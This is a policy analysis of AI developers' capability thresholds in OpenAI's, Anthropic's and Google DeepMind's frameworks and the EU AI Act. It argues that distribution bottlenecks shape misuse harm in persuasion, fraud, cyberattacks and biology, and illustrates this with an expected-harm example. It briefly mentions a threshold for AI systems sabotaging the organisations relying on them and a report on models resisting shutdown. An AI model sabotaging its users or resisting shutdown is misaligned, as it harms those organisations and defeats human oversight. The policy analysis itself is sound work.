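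A campaign might also need to convince only the few people whom others trust. About 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, according to figures that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite, and radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. A false consensus online would not reach most of the population directly, but it could reach them through the journalists, teachers and religious leaders who are online, unless those people refuse to pass it on. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes a network of AI meme accounts that had about 79,400 Instagram followers. Its operators wrote to well-known politicians and news outlets proposing to work together, but none agreed.

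## What this means for capability thresholds

AI companies first wrote capability thresholds for themselves in published safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

If distribution limits a harm, a test of the model's ability may trigger safeguards at the wrong point. The developer can still account for distribution when choosing those safeguards.

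### How three developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

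In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

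The High cyber level is already based on the idea that a particular bottleneck limits attacks, but removing that bottleneck may only expose another, such as the labour needed to extort victims.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It meets the higher one if it can replace the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists.

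The higher threshold therefore assumes that lack of expertise is the binding constraint on developing new weapons. The history of state programmes partly supports this, but it also suggests that poor organisation held them back, and a model may not fix that. The threshold is also hard to test, because no developer can let a team build such a weapon to see whether the model's help was enough.

Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds, but usage matters mainly in the one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. The policy lists no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate document it wrote to comply with California law.

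Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its thresholds in terms of harm. A model reaches the biology level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the cyber level is similar. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the thresholds as written depend on more than capability. But Google DeepMind relies mainly on tests of the model, which cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack.

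The companies also have to choose a baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, companies can notice small increases that add up. If ten models in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the last, the total increase would be about sixfold, but no model would look like a large advance on the one before.

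Once a model has crossed a threshold, however, all three companies may take rival models into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones. It must first confirm the release, and it must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if a comparison with rival models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

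These clauses make sense if attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, but they also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Anthropic gave a related reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

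### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biology and cybersecurity. It stopped in April 2025, saying that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. Those criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

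OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet, but experiments suggest some possibilities. Researchers can measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, but not how many people a campaign would get to take part in one. Advertisements were about as persuasive as chatbots in early 2025, so the chatbots' effect was not clearly new, and most of it faded within months. A swayed election is also hard to compare with a number of deaths or dollars.

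The criteria do not fully explain the decision, though. The same document created a list of "research categories" for risks that fall short of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to that list but left persuasion off it. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

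Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

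Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study in March. As in the other persuasion experiments, the researchers supplied the audience by recruiting participants. They recorded the participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. They then measured the participants' attitudes and behaviour again, as well as how often the AI tried to manipulate people.

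The two companies now disagree less than those decisions suggest. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and advises against very costly security for models that reach it, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation again but sets no levels for it. OpenAI says that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing before release.

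Both companies expect most of the protection against manipulation to come from outside the model. But Google DeepMind would have to justify releasing a model that crossed its threshold, while OpenAI has no level of persuasiveness at which it must hold a model back. Monitoring works only if the developer runs the model, so it would not have stopped the agents built on open-weight models that groups in Iran, China and Israel used in 2026.

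### User numbers in European law

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (EY, 2025). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on criteria that include test results, autonomy and access to tools.

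Two of the criteria, the number of registered end-users and the model's reach, concern users. For reach, the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. These criteria are not independent triggers for misuse, however. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities.

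A model's reach, measured by its number of users, also differs from an attacker's reach. A model with 10,000 business customers may have no malicious users, while one scammer using a little-known model can buy advertisements seen by millions. User numbers are more relevant to the risk that a popular chatbot will slant its answers, because its users are the audience. They are a poor guide to open-weight models, because people can run a downloaded copy without registering.

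Training compute is an even rougher measure of persuasion. In the British experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A rule based on compute would have treated the two models very differently. The advantage of using compute is that a developer knows the figure before release and cannot easily dispute it.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act, covers manipulation more directly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has developers always assess cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation partly by whom it targets, namely large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and lists the number of users among the circumstances to consider.

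Fraud largely falls outside these rules. OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. At the $40,000 average that the FBI recorded for AI-related complaints, losses of $1 billion would take 25,000 victims, usually spread across many separate incidents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar, at hundreds of billions of dollars. All the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, came to about $20 billion. It is reasonable to reserve the strictest rules for catastrophes, but a model that stays below these thresholds could still greatly increase fraud.

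### Two models at the same threshold

Suppose two developers build equally capable models that both cross a cyber threshold. One publishes its model's parameters, and the other gives access only to vetted users. The numbers in this example are invented.

There are 1,000 would-be attackers a year. Without either model, each has a 1% chance of success, and with one of them the chance rises to 3%. Each successful attack costs the victims $5 million. The extra harm is:

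extra harm = attackers who use the model × increase in success rate × loss per attack

If 600 attackers use the open-weight model, they carry out 12 extra successful attacks, which cost $60 million. If only six attackers get past the other developer's vetting, the expected extra loss is $600,000.

| Case | Attackers using the model | Extra successful attacks | Extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 6 | 0.12 | $0.6 million |
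| Vetted users only, with a 5% chance that thieves publish the model | 6 or 600 | 0.71 | $3.6 million |
| Open-weight | 600 | 12 | $60 million |
| Open-weight, when 500 of the 600 already had an equally good model | 100 newly helped | 2 | $10 million |

The two models have the same capability, but their expected harm differs a hundredfold. The threshold is still useful for the vetted model, because more than four-fifths of its expected harm comes from the small chance of theft. A developer therefore has good reason to protect a dangerous model's parameters even if almost nobody can use it.

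Current frameworks would treat the two releases differently. Google DeepMind weighs the scale of a release, what rival models can do and how often people have misused similar models. OpenAI bases its safeguards partly on how it plans to release a model, and publishing the parameters can trigger a new assessment. The difference in harm is therefore an argument against giving every model above a threshold the same safeguards, but none of the three companies does this.

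Models just below the threshold pose a harder problem. Suppose the threshold is a two-percentage-point increase in attackers' success rate, and a third model increases that rate by 1.9 points. If its developer publishes it and 600 attackers use it, the extra losses are $57 million, 95 times the extra losses from the vetted model if nobody steals that model. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk. A model's distribution therefore cannot trigger safeguards if the model is below the threshold, even though it can reduce them if the model is above it.

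A lower threshold would catch this model but also many that cause little harm. A developer could instead lower the threshold only for open-weight releases. In this example, a threshold of 0.02 points for open-weight models would match the expected harm of about two points for vetted ones. No existing test could measure such a small difference, so a workable rule would have to be much cruder.

### The case for testing capability

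A developer can test a model before anyone else uses it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence was only a few days old. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

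A rule based on user numbers or reports of abuse would have done nothing at that stage, since Astra had no public users. Testing also let OpenAI act while it was still unsure, because the company treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out. That caution is sensible when attackers might later find better ways to use the same model.

OpenAI also had a lot of discretion in how it responded. Its framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and allowed work that met them to continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, prompted by both Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost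 of the work it covered. These were substantial burdens, but outsiders could not have predicted from the threshold exactly which work would stop.

Developers also have direct control over their models but not over banks, phone companies or social networks. An AI company can withhold a model immediately, while governments may take years to agree on a rule requiring every bank in the world to check suspicious transfers.

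The argument is stronger for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw published parameters. Suppose that in the earlier example only one attacker in ten can turn an attack into money, so the open-weight model adds $6 million in losses instead of $60 million and its release looks much less dangerous. If a new payment service then lets all the attackers make money, the losses rise to $60 million. The developer of a hosted model could restrict access that day, but the developer of the open-weight model could not. A distribution bottleneck is therefore a weak reason to publish a dangerous model unless it is likely to last.

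A model that finds unknown software flaws can give cyberattackers access to their targets, so a regulator who waited for attackers to gain access by other means would act too late.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is less worrying for models that users reach through the developer's service, because people will probably notice small incidents before large ones and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is good for fraud and routine hacking but much weaker for biology, where the first successful attack might be the large one, and it does not apply to open-weight models.

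The main weakness of capability thresholds is that it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed them. The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology was too small to show whether AI reduced novices' success or more than doubled it, so a developer could in good faith read the evidence either way. The judgement can be harder still for newer models. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Although that threshold does not concern biology, the same difficulty is likely to arise wherever a model already does well on the available tests.

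### Alternatives to a fixed capability trigger

Regulators could instead limit estimated risk, for example to an expected loss of $100 million a year. This would deal with the two-model example because the limit would apply to harm rather than skill. Anthropic already moves partly in this direction with its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months and uses to assess the danger that remains after its safeguards.

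Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose the estimates of the number of attackers, the increase in their success rate and the loss per attack could each be three times too high or too low. The true figure for the open-weight model, estimated at $60 million, could then be anywhere from about $2 million to $1.6 billion. A developer who wanted to release the model could defend a figure well under the $100 million limit, and an opponent could defend one well over it.

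One compromise is to estimate risk when setting the threshold and then test only capability. For example, a regulator might use past incidents to decide how much help with hacking would be intolerable in an open-weight model, then choose a test for that level of help. Developers would have a clear standard, and the regulator could revise it as the number of attackers or the strength of defences changed. The risk estimates would still be uncertain, but developers and the regulator would not have to argue about them again at every release.

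Safeguards that depend on how a model is released need less information. OpenAI lists three ways to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. A developer that publishes the model's parameters can no longer monitor use or control access, and users can train away the refusals. An open-weight release therefore needs a much stronger case that the model itself is not dangerous. OpenAI says its tests should reflect this, for example by training the model further in ways an attacker might.

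Such rules work best when the dangerous capability is still rare. They do less to prevent the fraud and propaganda that open-weight models can already support. They could also keep useful models from researchers who cannot pass vetting or pay for a hosted service.

A trigger based on observed abuse would respond to what attackers do, including with models that did poorly on tests, but it has to allow for delay. If abuse doubles every two months and new safeguards take six months to introduce, abuse will be eight times the trigger level by the time the safeguards take effect, so a regulator would have to set the trigger at an eighth of the level it was willing to tolerate.

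Developers also find more abuse when they look harder for it. If a rule tightened restrictions on any company reporting 100 cases, the company with the best investigators could face them while one that kept no records avoided them. Reports from victims, banks and security firms would be a fairer basis for the rule, though these outsiders often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

The remaining alternative is to put duties on the organisations that supply the other inputs. Platforms can verify advertisers, banks can delay suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws faster, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, including open-weight models that no developer can withdraw. They also protect people from attackers who do not use AI.

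A duty helps most when the supplier is hard to replace and enough countries apply the rule, as the pharmacies that changed banks and the scam advertisements that left Taiwan showed. The penalty must also matter to the supplier, as Taiwan's fines did to Meta.

### Distribution as an excuse

Developers stand to gain from the idea that distribution limits misuse, because it suggests that somebody else should pay for the safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this objection to OpenAI's decision about persuasion. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thinks that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

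The objection is right about responsibility. If harm depends on both the model and the audience, a developer who halves the model's contribution halves the harm, even if a platform could have done more. Platforms could likewise excuse themselves by blaming AI companies for the quality of the fakes.

But that doesn't mean OpenAI should have kept its old threshold, which measured extreme persuasive skill and would have missed the more likely danger of moderate skill with a huge audience. The former Critical level, as quoted by Mowshowitz, required content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief they would normally resist. The best model in the November 2025 tests moved about 19% of participants to the other side of an issue. A model that persuaded only 1% of its users would be far below the old Critical level, but with 100 million users it would still change a million minds.

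OpenAI gave up the possibility that persuasion tests could delay a release. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has reviewed, and the company publishes its test results for major releases. Usage rules and investigations mostly take effect after release. They are useful, as the 30 exposed influence operations show, but they do not require OpenAI to decide in advance how persuasive a model must be to need stronger safeguards.

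A developer that believes distribution is what limits misuse should be willing to help monitor and restrict it. It could tell platforms about accounts linked to misuse, publish how often it finds abuse, and give outside researchers enough data to check whether campaigns reach anyone. OpenAI already does some of this through its takedown reports. The argument that distribution limits misuse is least convincing from a company that publishes a model's parameters, since it cannot see who uses the model or cut them off.

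### How the approaches fit the four domains

| Approach | Persuasion | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Weak, because audiences vary more than persuasiveness | Weak, because existing models already write well enough | Strong for unknown flaws, weaker for routine attacks | Strong in principle, but tests are imprecise |
| Limit on estimated risk | Hard, because nobody can predict the audience | Feasible if platforms and banks share data | Feasible for common attacks | Very uncertain, because attacks are so rare |
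| Safeguards that depend on release | Helpful for new abilities | Limited, since current open-weight models are good enough | Strong while the capability is rare | Strong, since nobody can recall a model |
| Trigger based on user numbers | Helpful for slanted chatbots | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Trigger based on observed abuse | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful for routine attacks | Probably too late |
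| Duties on other organisations | Platforms | Platforms, phone companies and banks | Software makers and network owners | DNA and equipment suppliers |

For persuasion, the right approach depends on who controls the audience. Platforms are well placed to stop a covert campaign, but their rules on fake accounts and advertising would not apply to the owner of a popular chatbot. It would be sensible to regulate such owners once their chatbot reaches a set number of users, perhaps by requiring them to let outsiders compare its answers with those of its rivals.

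Capability thresholds suit fraud least of the four domains. Scammers need a model that can translate and hold a friendly conversation, and developers have already published many that can. If a developer held back a stronger model, scammers could keep using those. Holding it back could still matter if it could do work that scammers now need skilled staff for, such as making the final request for money. Duties on advertising platforms and banks would affect scams regardless of the model used, and losses reported by victims could show whether the duties were working.

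Different cyberattackers call for different rules. Better passwords would have done more against the Russian-speaking criminal in the AWS case than a capability threshold for finding unknown flaws. A model like Astra threatens well-protected systems too. Testing it before release gives defenders time to fix flaws, if the developer uses the delay to help them.

The case for acting on capability before anyone has caused harm is strongest in biology, because regulators cannot wait to learn from attacks. But the laboratory evidence of uplift is weak, so a threshold should not be the only protection. Screening DNA orders would still help even if a developer misjudged a model's ability or thieves stole its parameters.
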